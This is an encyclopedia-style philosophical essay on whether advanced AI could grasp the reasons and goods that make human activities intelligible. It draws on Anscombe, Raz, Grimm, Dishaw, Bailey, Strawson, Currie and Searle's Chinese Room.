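# Whether advanced AI could be unable to understand what makes human activities explicable

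## What it means for a human activity to be explicable

An activity is explicable if its participants can make its point and standards clear to one another by giving reasons. Chess, medicine, friendship and mourning are all explicable. A chess player can tell a beginner why a draw was worth fighting for, and the beginner, who had seen only pieces moving, starts to see it too. Some philosophers hold that many human goods depend on such explanations, and that an artificial intelligence (AI) might fail to grasp what people are explaining however capable it became in other respects. Others think that a good enough machine could learn anything people can communicate to one another. The main ideas in the dispute come from the philosophy of action and the theory of value, and are older than present AI. Large language models (LLMs) have made the dispute more pressing. Developers train them to continue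 very large amounts of text, which includes many of the explanations people give one another, and then train them further to act as assistants or agents.

A woman spends her afternoons beside a dying friend. The doctors have stopped treatment, a nurse manages the morphine, and he sleeps through most of each visit. Her young niece asks why she goes when there is nothing she can do. She might answer that nobody should have to die alone, that they have been friends for forty years, or that he would have done it for her. None of these answers names a result of the visits, but the niece will probably understand, and if she doesn't, her aunt can say more. The aunt can also explain what doing it well involves, such as keeping quiet when he is tired, not burdening him with her own fear, and going home if he would rather be alone. Someone who only logged the visits might predict the next one accurately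 without knowing why she goes. A machine that had read her answers, and a million like them, might understand her reasons as the niece does, or it might only be able to predict her visits.

### Asking why, and where the asking stops

The niece is asking "Why?", and in *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of that question applies to it. A request for a mere cause is not the relevant sense, so "I was startled" does not show that someone knocked a cup off a table intentionally. The question does not apply if the agent answers that she did not know she was doing the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* lists answers that show it does apply. The agent may mention something future ("to end the war"), interpret what she is doing ("out of curiosity"), or cite something past as her ground for doing someone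 good or harm. She may also answer "No particular reason". Anscombe argued that this could not be the answer every time, since then no one would ever act intentionally, and that in some cases it makes no sense. For example, if the aunt gave no particular reason for six weeks of afternoons, her niece would understand the words but still not understand why she did it.

The answers to why someone is doing something form an order, in which each action is done for the sake of the next. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to send poisoned water to a house, and sends the water to kill the people inside. He may also be clicking out a rhythm and casting an odd shadow on the rock behind him. All of these descriptions are true, and a film would show the shadow as plainly as the pumping. But his reasons connect moving his arm, pumping and poisoning the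 people into a single activity that doesn't include casting the shadow.

The series of answers to "What for?" eventually comes to an end. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of someone standing in line at an amusement park to get tickets, who wants the tickets in order to ride the roller coaster, and rides it because it is fun. Fun is what is good about the whole outing, rather than a further thing the rider is trying to bring about by riding. Anscombe calls this sort of description a desirability characterisation. It shows what someone sees as good in the thing wanted, and leaves no room for another "What for?". Millgram calls it a conversation stopper, and remarks that anyone who went on to ask why a person would want to have fun would not be competent in our practice of exchanging explanations. One can still ask what kind of fun it is and, if the answer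 is that it's thrilling, how it is thrilling. Millgram sees no limit to how long a series of such questions could run.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man says that he wants a saucer of mud. He has no use for it and can mention nothing good about having it; he merely wants it. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (Lenman, 2005) quotes her remark that to say only that one wants something in this way is "to deprive the word of sense". If the man added that the smell took him back to the river he grew up beside, we would understand why he wanted the mud.

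Anscombe thought that there are many forms of good and that different kinds of description can make an activity explicable. She did not think that any of them compels everyone who hears it. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she requires that the feature a person has in mind really be a form of good, but allows that he may be mistaken in thinking that the thing he wants has it. A desirability characterisation also does not put an action beyond criticism. Anscombe gives the example of a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. His answer ends the series of "What for?" questions, but what he does is still monstrous. Understanding what makes an activity explicable is therefore different from approving of it, for a machine as much as for a historian.

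Lenman objects that Anscombe's saucer of mud example does not show what she wanted it to show. If the man says that he desires someone to bring a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, everyone knows exactly what he wants, which is why everyone thinks him odd. Knowing what a person wants is different from seeing why anyone would want it, and talk of depriving a word of sense blurs the two. This objection seems right, and it shows that the man is not talking nonsense. But it does not affect the second kind of intelligibility, which is the kind in dispute over machines. A system could identify the object of every human want without seeing why anyone would want any of them.

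Lenman goes further and suggests that the features we call desirable may come from our settled habits of wanting and liking, rather than being their source. When a man in a restaurant says that he wants a fish, we know he means to eat one, and when he says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand, we know he means to catch one. We understand him easily because we know what people ordinarily want. If Lenman is right, a want is intelligible because of its place in a large and stable pattern, and machine learning is good at finding patterns. But if the wanter has to see the thing as good, and the listener has to see it that way too or at least know what it is like to do so, a complete record of the pattern might not be enough. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

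### Values that need a practice

The aunt's answers rely on friendship, which she did not invent. In *The Practice of Value*, his Tanner Lectures, the legal philosopher Raz (2001) argued that values are intelligible and that many of them would not exist without social practices. By "intelligible" he meant that values are by nature things that valuers can appreciate and engage with. Saying that nobody can understand a novel is a criticism of it. And where something has value, people can explain why. Opera, for example, is excellent partly because of the way it combines music, words and acting to heighten our sense of central human experiences.

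The narrow part of his claim about dependence, which he called the special thesis, is that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. The broad part, the general thesis, is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on practices, either directly or through other values that do. A practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They don't need a good theory of the value, and may even mistake it for something else.

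This doctrine is weaker than it may seem. Raz held that a value can outlast the practices that brought it into being. Greek tragedy needed its original practices to come into existence, but its forms of excellence have survived them. He also held that a practice is not enough to create a value, since people can build elaborate practices around things that are worthless or evil. Nor did he think that values are mere conventions. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because other people give them, but that custom is no reason why lilies are beautiful. He also rejected relativism, holding that once a value exists, it bears on everyone, including people in societies that have never heard of it.

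Raz also exempted four classes of value from the special thesis: pure sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature, many values that serve to make others possible (such as freedom), and the value of people themselves. Even so, appreciating a sunset as beautiful requires culturally acquired concepts, and freedom would have little point without worthwhile things to do with it. Raz thought that the values that can give a life meaning all depend on practices in some way. Being a doctor can help make a life meaningful in a way that not being a murderer cannot. The dying man's worth as a person and the relief that morphine brings need no practice to sustain them, but a close friend's loyalty does. Raz held that society shapes both what close friends feel and what it is fitting for them to do about it.

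The special thesis does not imply that a machine with no part in these practices could not understand the values that depend on them. It concerns what has to happen for a value to exist, and Raz explicitly allowed that people can know a value from records alone after its practices have died out. An LLM has more records than any classicist. But Raz's account of what it takes to understand a value gives some reason to doubt that a machine could do so. John knows the bus timetable perfectly, but nobody would call him a good judge of bus journeys. Jane, who is a good judge of wine, weighs many considerations whose bearing on one another she could never fully set out, and her knowledge is linked to her imagination, her feelings and her readiness to act. Such understanding is largely implicit, and Raz thought that people pass it on through personal contact. He had no occasion to ask whether text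 could replace that contact.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* adds two terms. A practice is a shared human activity with its own standards of doing well, such as chess, medicine or friendship. An internal good is one that people can specify and have only through a particular practice or one like it. *Missing the point?*, an essay on a University of Edinburgh blog, gives MacIntyre's example of chess, whose internal goods include particular kinds of tactical awareness and strategic imagination. Money, status and power are external goods, which a player might as easily get from something else. Newcomers have to submit to the standards of the game, often with guidance from a more experienced player, before they can have its internal goods. A cheat can win the prize money but loses all the goods specific to chess. MacIntyre also thought that people without experience of a practice are poor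 judges of its internal goods, which would count against a machine if reading about a practice is not experience of it. A chess program's strength does not show whether it has the internal goods, since it could win with or without them.

### Explaining machines to people

In AI ethics, "explicability" names a principle about AI systems rather than human activities. Luciano Floridi and his colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a heading for demands that AI be transparent and accountable. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) takes the principle to cover both how an algorithm works and who is responsible for the way it works. The usual example is a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse someone a loan. Cheon argues that there is a duty to make the algorithm explicable to both the bank officer who relies on it and the applicant, though other duties can outweigh this one.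 In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) thinks the principle has the wrong target. On this view, the refusal needs explaining because of the harm it may do, whatever process produced it.

That debate is about explaining machines to people, whereas the question here is whether a machine could understand people's explanations of what they do. A system might do well at one and badly at the other. For example, its makers could trace every step by which it turned down a loan even if it had no grasp of why a person might want a house. The two subjects are still connected. Robbins observes that an explanation of a decision helps only those who already know which considerations are acceptable grounds for it, and people learn that from practices such as lending, sentencing and medicine.

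### What a machine's understanding could consist in

People who disagree about whether a machine understands something often mean different things by the word. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings with a framework of four elements. Understanding may consist in having the right internal model, meaning representations or procedures that capture how the parts of the subject are related. Or it may consist in abilities, such as making correct predictions and saying what would happen if things were different. One can add to either a requirement about causal history, that the model or ability must have come from the right sort of contact with its subject. One can also add a requirement about experience, that the system must feel something.

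They test the elements on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a finite table of observations and gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs on a certain test. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. EQUATION is right for only 76% of the same inputs because the formula ignores air resistance. Which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects?

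If understanding consists in the score, LOOK-UP understands better, by seven percentage points. If internal models matter, EQUATION does, because it contains the dependence of distance on the square of the time, while LOOK-UP contains a list. An account in terms of abilities can also favour EQUATION, provided that the test includes new cases. For a time of 1.5 seconds, which is not in the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION gives about 11 metres. Causal history gives a less clear verdict. LOOK-UP's entries may be real measurements that include air resistance, which would tie it closely to actual falling objects, though hardly to gravity in general. EQUATION's origin is unspecified, but its success suggests that measurements shaped it too. Experience does not distinguish the programs, but Chen and colleagues think it may still explain why people deny understanding to the man in John Searle's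 Chinese Room, who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book.

They do not choose among these accounts, but they insist on distinguishing evidence that a system understands from whatever its understanding consists in. The example of a friend at a dying man's bedside shows why this matters. A program with a big enough stock of gentle remarks could do well on a test of what to say to the dying, but it would be a LOOK-UP. It would be more telling to vary the case, asking whether a hired sitter would do as well as the friend, and whether it matters if the man no longer knows she is there or if she comes because she is in his will. Sound answers to questions that nobody had written down before would be good evidence of an ability, and some evidence of a model behind it.

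A critic who cares about causal history would point out that the program has never been at a bedside, and a defender would reply that the people who wrote its training text had. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that truly understanding someone in grief requires experiencing what grief is like, and they expect both history and experience to matter more when the machine is a therapist or companion than when it is a tool. But they also raise the possibility that understanding love consists in having an internal model of it, and that living through love might be the only way to build that model. Experience would then matter only as a way to build the model, which raises the question of whether a machine could build the same one from other people's reports.

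### If people can explain it, why could a machine not learn it?

There is a short argument that advanced AI could understand what makes human activities explicable. Participants can explain the point of an explicable activity in words. LLMs learn from words, including a vast number of these explanations. If words can convey something to one learner, they can convey it to any other learner with enough ability. So a sufficiently able LLM could understand the point of the activity. Nearly all objections are to the step from one learner to any learner, and they take three forms.

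One view is that explanation relies on a shared background. "He would have done it for me" is enough of an explanation for the niece because she already knows about favours, fear and being left alone, most of which nobody taught her in words. Lenman's fish and Raz's judge of wine lend this view some support. The natural reply is that people also write about this background often, in novels, letters and complaints. How much of it a learner can recover from that writing is then an empirical question.

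Another view is that an explanation works only if the listener sees something as good. "It's fun" is a satisfying answer only to someone who cares about fun. A listener to whom nothing mattered might learn which phrases end a conversation, much as a deaf student of music might learn which symphonies critics admire. However, people do seem to understand goods they don't care about themselves. An atheist can see why a pilgrim walks to Santiago. But the atheist cares deeply about other things and can reason from those, and it is not obvious that a machine has anything comparable to reason from.

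The remaining form of the claim is that understanding is something other than computation, so no program understands anything just by running. If this is true, running a program would not be enough for a machine to understand friendship, but it would not be enough to understand falling objects either. The claim therefore gives no reason to think that human activities in particular are beyond AI's understanding.

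This discussion raises three claims about AI, and people often argue for one with evidence that is relevant to another. The capacity claim is that an AI could not understand what makes some human activities explicable. Unless no test can detect understanding, we would expect such an AI to answer some questions about the bedside wrongly, and more training would not fix the problem.

According to the participation claim, an AI may give good answers and track these features but has no standing in the practice that gives them meaning. The system can tell a tactful visit from a clumsy one, but it is nobody's friend and owes nobody a visit, and nobody could feel let down by it in the way the dying man would if the aunt stopped coming.

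According to the mutuality claim, some goods require that another person understand you, whatever an AI grasps. The visits may help the dying man partly because his visitor knows what he is facing and will face it herself one day. Yao (2017), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, makes a similar connection, proposing that the relevant kind of intelligibility for desires is the kind we need in order to respond to people's conduct and motives with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Flawless answers from a machine would refute the capacity claim but would not affect the mutuality claim. The mutuality claim would gain support if patients took less comfort in kind words after learning that a machine had written them, though this would not be evidence about what the machine had grasped.

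## Arguments that understanding a person differs from understanding a mechanism

Many philosophers have thought that grasping a person's reason for acting takes a different kind of understanding from grasping a cause. They often call this kind *Verstehen*, the German word for "understanding". A doctor can explain the trembling of a dying man's hand by naming a drug or a damaged nerve. But if the man pushes away a spoonful of soup, his visitor wants to know his reason, which may be that he is tired of soup or that he has decided to stop eating. If these philosophers are right, a machine might predict people as well as it predicts the weather and still not understand them.

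### Verstehen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Giambattista Vico, who argued in the eighteenth century that we have a special insight into whatever human beings have made, including their actions. Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) applied it to the sciences, arguing that history and the other human sciences deal with lived experience, which includes emotion and will as well as belief. To understand an episode in someone's life, we have to see how it serves what that person thinks makes life worth living. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) held that historians, unlike geologists, must look through events to the thoughts within them and rethink those thoughts for themselves. On this view, a psychologist who had charted exactly how Abraham Lincoln's hopes, fears and beliefs depended on one another would still not know what it was to see the world as Lincoln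 did.

The sociologist Max Weber wanted both kinds of explanation. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he describes a man chopping wood. We can see what the man is doing, but we understand why only when we learn his motive, such as earning a wage or working off a rage. Weber thought that such an interpretation remains a hypothesis until evidence supports it, and that a regularity with no intelligible meaning remains incomprehensible however precisely we can calculate its probability. The second point is close to what people now fear about machines that predict behaviour. But Weber did not think we must resemble the people we understand, and remarked that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar.

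Dilthey, Collingwood and Weber imply different requirements for an AI. Dilthey's view seems to require feeling and will, and therefore consciousness, so it would support the claim that a machine without them can't understand what makes human activities explicable. Collingwood thought that historians could re-enact thoughts but not sensations or feelings. A system that could work through Caesar's reasons for crossing the Rubicon might meet his standard, if machines can think at all. Weber's view requires only an interpretation of a person's motive that makes sense and fits the evidence.

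According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, Dilthey changed his mind in his last decade and concluded that lived experience does not by itself amount to understanding, even of oneself. He thought reliable understanding has to come from interpreting what people express in words, actions and works. An LLM's training data consists largely of such expressions, but Dilthey assumed that the interpreter was also a living person.

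The positivist critics of *Verstehen* thought that this last requirement added little to an explanation. They argued that it is easy to project one's own concerns onto someone else, and that people often can't explain events they have lived through, so reliving another person's experience need not explain it either. If they were right, it is less obvious that a machine's lack of human experience is a handicap. Hans-Georg Gadamer objected instead that nobody can step out of their own outlook into another. He thought we understand others by letting our outlook and theirs modify each other. A sceptic about machines could use this view, since it implies that an interpreter needs an outlook to start from.

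### Grimm's argument

The contrast between reasons and causes may not be enough to separate understanding people from understanding mechanisms. Grimm (2016) argues in *Why Study History?* that understanding something means grasping its structure, or how its elements depend on one another. Actions have structure in this sense, as volcanoes and cells do. For example, Alexander's decision to invade India in 326 BC depended on his desire to reach the ends of the world and his belief that the invasion would take him there. A historian who grasps this is doing much the same kind of thing as a volcanologist who grasps how the parts of a volcano depend on one another.

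In another article of the same year, *How Understanding People Differs from Understanding the Natural World*, Grimm argued that understanding people takes more than grasping structure. Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, sets out the argument in steps. An observer may know what caused an action without knowing what the agent was after. If she learns which belief and desire he acted on, the desire may still strike her as bizarre. She can then learn about the rest of his beliefs and desires, and those of the people around him, until she sees how they all fit together, but a perfectly coherent set of desires can still be baffling.

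Grimm thinks she still wouldn't understand the man if she simulated him by pretending to want what he wants and working out what to do next. If he is devoted to collecting Anscombe's saucers of mud, she could predict his actions "but still feel perplexed by the whole project". At each stage she has grasped more structure without understanding him, and Grimm concludes that she needs a different attitude. She has to see the man's goal as in some way good or worth choosing, which Grimm calls understanding-as-taking-to-be-good.

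To test this, imagine a dealer who supplies a collector of matchbox labels. She knows that he wants Swedish labels from before 1900, pays double for one that completes a series, and refuses any that have been retouched. For ten years she predicts every purchase he makes, and she could also say what he would have bought if prices had doubled. But she sees nothing in collecting and regards the labels as litter she can sell. Grimm would say that she understands how the collecting works but not why anyone would do it, and she would probably agree. Suppose the man then tells her that nobody meant the labels to last a week, and that each one is a careful little drawing that a stranger once carried in a pocket. If she now sees what he sees in them, she has gained something other than accuracy about his purchases, because her predictions were already perfect.

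She might have gained other abilities, such as guessing that he would love a box of old orange wrappers, though he has never bought one, or that an album of flawless reproductions would not interest him. If seeing the good in collecting gives someone such abilities, we can test machines for them, and Grimm's argument gives no reason to expect that machines would fail. If it makes no difference to anything the dealer could say or do, it is hard to see how we could tell who sees that good, even among people. Grimm's condition, as stated, concerns evaluative judgement and does not mention consciousness or emotion. It would support the capacity claim only with a further argument that an AI cannot take anything to be good.

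Morales-Carbonell agrees that we want more than a list of someone's beliefs and desires, but doubts that what Grimm adds is different in kind from grasping structure. He takes Grimm to mean that we find a thing desirable, in the relevant sense, when we recognise that we could desire it ourselves. He argues that we learn what we could desire in the same ways we learn what others could. We might judge that Sven could want chocolate because he has eaten it before, because his sister, who has similar tastes, eats it, or because we can imagine him wanting it. Past behaviour isn't enough, because we already had to attribute desires to explain it, so we must rely mostly on imagination. But to imagine how someone could want a thing, we have to imagine their circumstances, history and culture, and how the thing fits into them, all of which is structure. Judging what we ourselves could want takes a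 more detailed picture than judging what Sven could want, but we use the same method.

If this is right, the dealer was missing some fine-grained structure, and a machine could in principle acquire it. Grimm could reply that how we reach a judgement differs from what we judge. A juror may reach a verdict by studying a timeline, but the verdict is not another entry in the timeline. He could also deny that being able to desire something is the same as seeing good in it. An ex-smoker knows he could want a cigarette but may see nothing good about having one. The second reply seems to me a serious problem for the reduction.

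Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. When we vividly imagine ourselves in someone's place, we may find ourselves wanting what they want. He thinks these desires are real but don't lead us to act, because the beliefs that go with them are only imaginary. Understanding someone in this way takes more than grasping structure, and a machine without desires could not do it. But he doubts that we need it to understand other people, so a machine's inability to do it would only weakly support the capacity claim.

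### Understanding people we disagree with

Grimm's condition also seems too demanding. Dishaw (2024), in *Being Understood*, objects that it would prevent us from understanding anyone with whom we deeply disagree about what is worth doing. It would even prevent us from understanding some people who are at odds with their own judgment. Dishaw describes a young scholar who has concluded that they ought to spend June with their family, but who stays undecided because of all the work they could get done instead. The scholar does not think that the work justifies the indecision. An older mentor, who no longer cares so much about professional success, remembers what it was like to care that much and understands the scholar. Dishaw proposes that to understand someone is to see their reasons as justifying what they do, whether or not one believes those reasons justify it, much as one can see a stick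 half under water as bent while knowing that it is straight.

O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, also thinks that Grimm asks too much, but she ties understanding more closely to judgement. She supposes that Al Gore conceded the 2000 American presidential election because he did not want to risk political unrest, and imagines three observers. The first hears his reasons and decides that he was right. The second cannot see why avoiding unrest should matter more than keeping a Republican out of office, and begins to wonder about Gore's psychology. The third thinks that he should have held out longer, but finds his reasons weighty and can think of no decisive reason against conceding. O'Brien holds that the second observer does not understand the concession as a rational response to Gore's situation, whereas the other two do, because they judge it to be justified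 or at least permissible.

On her view, nobody can fully understand an unjustified action in this way, and anyone who thinks they do has misjudged the reasons. We could explain only the psychology of Anscombe's Nazi. On Dishaw's view, a historian can also see how the Nazi viewed his reasons, which is closer to what we expect of historians.

O'Brien's condition requires sound evaluative judgement but makes no reference to feeling. It would support the capacity claim if machines could not weigh reasons well, which we can test. Dishaw's condition is harder to classify because something has to *appear* to be a good reason, and he does not say whether the appearance must be conscious. His mentor relies on a memory of feeling the pull of success. An AI would have to rely on other people's descriptions of that pull, as readers of novels often do, though readers can also draw on their own feelings.

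### Wanting to be understood

People want to be understood as well as to understand others, and Dishaw's main example is about being understood. Ava has decided to leave her job of twenty years because it has become dull and she fears she is making no difference in the world. She tells her spouse, Mia, who says "Noted" and believes every word. Ava feels alone, even though they agree about everything. In another version, Mia cheerfully explains that people of Ava's age tend to report lower satisfaction and often make big changes. Mia may even be able to say whether Ava would have resigned if she had been single or worked there for only ten years. But none of this is among Ava's reasons, and she can fairly complain that Mia isn't trying to understand her.

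Dishaw explains the complaint by saying that when Mia merely takes Ava's word for everything, Ava just gets her own beliefs back. Someone who understands Ava grasps her reasons for themselves and gets them right, so Ava is present, as she really is, in another person's thoughts. He regards this as a way of being with another person and thinks it matters for its own sake.

A chatbot can fail Ava in both of Mia's ways, by agreeing with everything or by offering statistics. But a machine that worked out Ava's reasons for itself and got them right might meet both of Dishaw's conditions. His account therefore supports the mutuality claim only if we add that the thoughts must belong to *someone*. That premise is about consciousness or personhood, and his analysis of understanding doesn't establish it.

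Olivia Bailey's account comes closer to supplying it. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) defines empathy as emotionally charged, imaginative perspective-taking and argues that it is the only source of "humane understanding", the direct apprehension that another person's emotion is intelligible. If Mia imagined ten more years in that office and felt some of Ava's dread, she would grasp directly why dread seems a fitting response. She could not gain this understanding by inferring from a list of facts that dread is common in such cases. Bailey also argues that people need others to understand them in this way for its own sake, not just because it makes help more likely. In related work, she suggests that people may need empathy even when their emotional outlook is somewhat vicious. A man consumed by envy of his brother may need a friend to see why he feels it,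 but then the friend has to feel some of the envy's appeal, which is uncomfortable to ask of a good person.

Bailey's argument explicitly requires emotion, and presumably conscious emotion. If machines feel nothing, the argument supports a narrow version of the capacity claim, that they cannot have humane understanding. But that conclusion follows from how she defines humane understanding. It does not imply that a machine would be wrong about which emotions are fitting, or unable to explain why. The argument gives more support to the mutuality claim, because she thinks people need another person to feel the force of their emotion.

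P. F. Strawson drew a related contrast in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. We usually deal with other people as participants in a relationship, which leaves us open to gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. But we can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. A nurse may do this with a delirious patient, someone may do it by putting another person's decision down to her age, and any of us may do it for a while when we are tired of being involved. Strawson wrote that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we may fight him or even negotiate with him, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him.

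Strawson's contrast does not support the capacity claim, because the objective attitude need not be any less accurate. It is more relevant to the participation claim. An AI might know exactly when resentment is apt and yet be something nobody has reason to resent. For Strawson, attitudes such as resentment are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. To take part, an AI would therefore need to have good or ill will towards us and be able to mind how we treat it. That requires more than evaluative judgement, and many people would say it also requires emotion. People who thank or swear at a chatbot show that they have these attitudes, but this does not show that the chatbot has good or ill will towards them.

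### Understanding a chatbot in return

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues that we cannot empathise with ChatGPT on any of three standard accounts of empathy. If empathy means sharing or responding to another's emotions, we cannot empathise with ChatGPT because it has none. Empathy may instead mean understanding what someone values in the way they value it. Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist who has to choose between staying in her Californian beach community and leaving to study law. To understand Sarah, we have to see what this coast and these neighbours mean to her, not just list education, community and justice as her values. Currie finds nothing that ChatGPT values in this way, and no needs or interests that we could help it meet.

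Currie draws on Eric Schwitzgebel's view that really believing something involves more than being ready to say it. For example, people who really believe that women are as intelligent as men are not surprised when a woman says something clever. Currie argues that ChatGPT's answers do not fit with the rest of its behaviour in this way. She holds that a point of view is unified, coherent and responsive to the world, and that ChatGPT has none for us to adopt.

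Currie's case is weakest where she says that ChatGPT only tracks which words tend to occur together, and cannot reason about relations or change its later behaviour in light of what it learns. She is writing about GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and these claims are not true of current models, which reason about relations and revise their plans mid-task when they discover a mistake. She also quotes ChatGPT's denial that it has preferences, but acknowledges the objection that its training may explain such answers. Her point about interests is stronger, because even if a system reasons well, it may be that nothing can go well or badly for it.

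If Currie is right that a chatbot has no point of view to take up, understanding between a person and a chatbot could not be mutual, because the person would have nothing to understand in return. The chatbot might still understand the person. Currie treats that as an open question, and grants for the sake of argument that ChatGPT may track our mental states. Many people feel understood by a counsellor whose life they know almost nothing about. Her conclusion therefore does not bear on the capacity claim, and it supports the mutuality claim only for goods that require understanding in both directions, such as friendship.

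### Could a system see something as good without feeling anything?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Currie herself borrows a broadly functional account of valuing from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an agent's cognitive system gets the agent to pursue things by getting the agent to value them. If valuing depends only on how a system works, a machine could represent something as good and be motivated by it without feeling anything.

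A system that looks after the matchbox labels might spend its limited budget on saving a fine label from damp rather than a dull one that would sell for more. It might turn down a perfect reproduction. It might also suggest a reason the collector had not thought of for keeping a torn label, then change its mind when someone shows that the label is a forgery. If it did these things without instructions for each case, a functionalist would say that it sees something good in the labels. It would seem to meet Grimm's condition, and O'Brien's too if its judgements were sound.

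An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn counts against a simpler version of this reply. Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence, and he sees nothing good in turning radios on. A machine whose training had given it only a disposition to preserve labels would likewise see nothing good in preserving them. The functionalist can reply that, unlike the radio man, the label-keeping system can say what is good about a label, weigh that against other things, and recognise when it was mistaken. Someone who thinks the system still sees no good in the labels needs to say what it lacks.

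Bailey's work suggests that the system lacks feeling, through which we grasp directly what it has only worked out. The functionalist could answer that emotions are functional states too, or concede that only creatures that feel have humane understanding. The concession would do little to weaken the capacity claim, since the system could still explain the point of collecting and apply it to new cases. It would matter more to someone like Ava, who may want a listener to feel some of her dread.

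None of this shows that any existing LLM sees anything as good. Fluent writing is not enough evidence, since the dealer could have written the collector a charming letter about his labels while still thinking of them as litter. A system would provide better evidence if it protected something without being told to, even though this hindered its other goals, and could give a good reason for doing so.

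## Arguments that understanding is more than computation

John Searle thought that no program could understand even a single word just by running, while functionalists think that the right program could see something good in a matchbox label. Searle's argument is one of four well-known objections to AI made between 1972 and 1980, along with those of Hubert Dreyfus, John Haugeland and Joseph Weizenbaum. At that time, programmers wrote most AI systems by hand, as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. LLMs acquire their abilities through training, so an objection to the older programs may not apply to them.

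### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could also give this answer, because they contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story.

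Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and handing some back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, or that they regard what he hands back as answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything that a computer following those instructions would do, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand the Chinese stories either.

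Searle later restated the argument as a "derivation from axioms", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls it. The first axiom is that programs are purely formal, because they operate on symbols by their shape (syntax). The second is that minds have contents, so that a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers (semantics). The third is that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it. Running a program is therefore not enough to give anything a mind. The thought experiment is meant to support the third axiom. Searle still held that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He thought other materials might also produce understanding if they had the same causal powers as brains.

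Critics at Berkeley told Searle that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the man's ignorance shows only that the part of him that speaks English doesn't understand. If we asked him in Chinese what the angry customer in the story should have done, he would give a sensible answer, and if we then asked him in English what he had been talking about, he would have no idea. Searle takes the English answer to settle the matter, but his critics deny that it does. He also objected that by their reasoning his stomach would understand things, since it processes information in some sense, but a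 stomach can't answer questions about stories as the system in his example can.

Another reply, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Here too he describes what the man knows, but the claim was about the robot. Systems of roughly this kind now exist. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents that consist of an LLM and a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds back the results of its actions. Many of these models also process images.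 They ask whether the thing to study is the model, the system or the environment, which is close to what Searle and Berkeley disagreed about.

A trained network is still a program, even though nobody wrote the rules it follows. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) argue that hand-written rules are just a special case of machine learning. For example, a rule that B follows from A is a conditional probability with the uncertainty removed. Both kinds of system run as a sequence of computational steps, and the two authors conclude that we can explain what these systems do without supposing that they understand anything. Searle's premise that programs are formal seems to apply to LLMs. But we could in principle also describe every event in the niece's brain without mentioning her aunt, and she would still be thinking about her aunt. In *What Enables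 a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman argued that even ordinary computers without AI programs have a significant subset of the features of human understanding. He thought that whether they *really* understand was a matter of definition.

Searle stipulated that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a machine could explain why the aunt visits her dying friend, and answer any further question about the visit, without understanding it. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect an AI to make mistakes about human activities, and it supports the capacity claim only in a form that no test could confirm.

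### Seeing what is relevant

Unlike Searle, Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programs would fail in practice. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past performance, jockey and competition. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. No list could include every fact of this kind, and a program that checked everything it knew would never place a bet. An experienced gambler who hears about the fight sees at once that it matters. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that some things stand out to people, and they never consider the rest, because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the situation.

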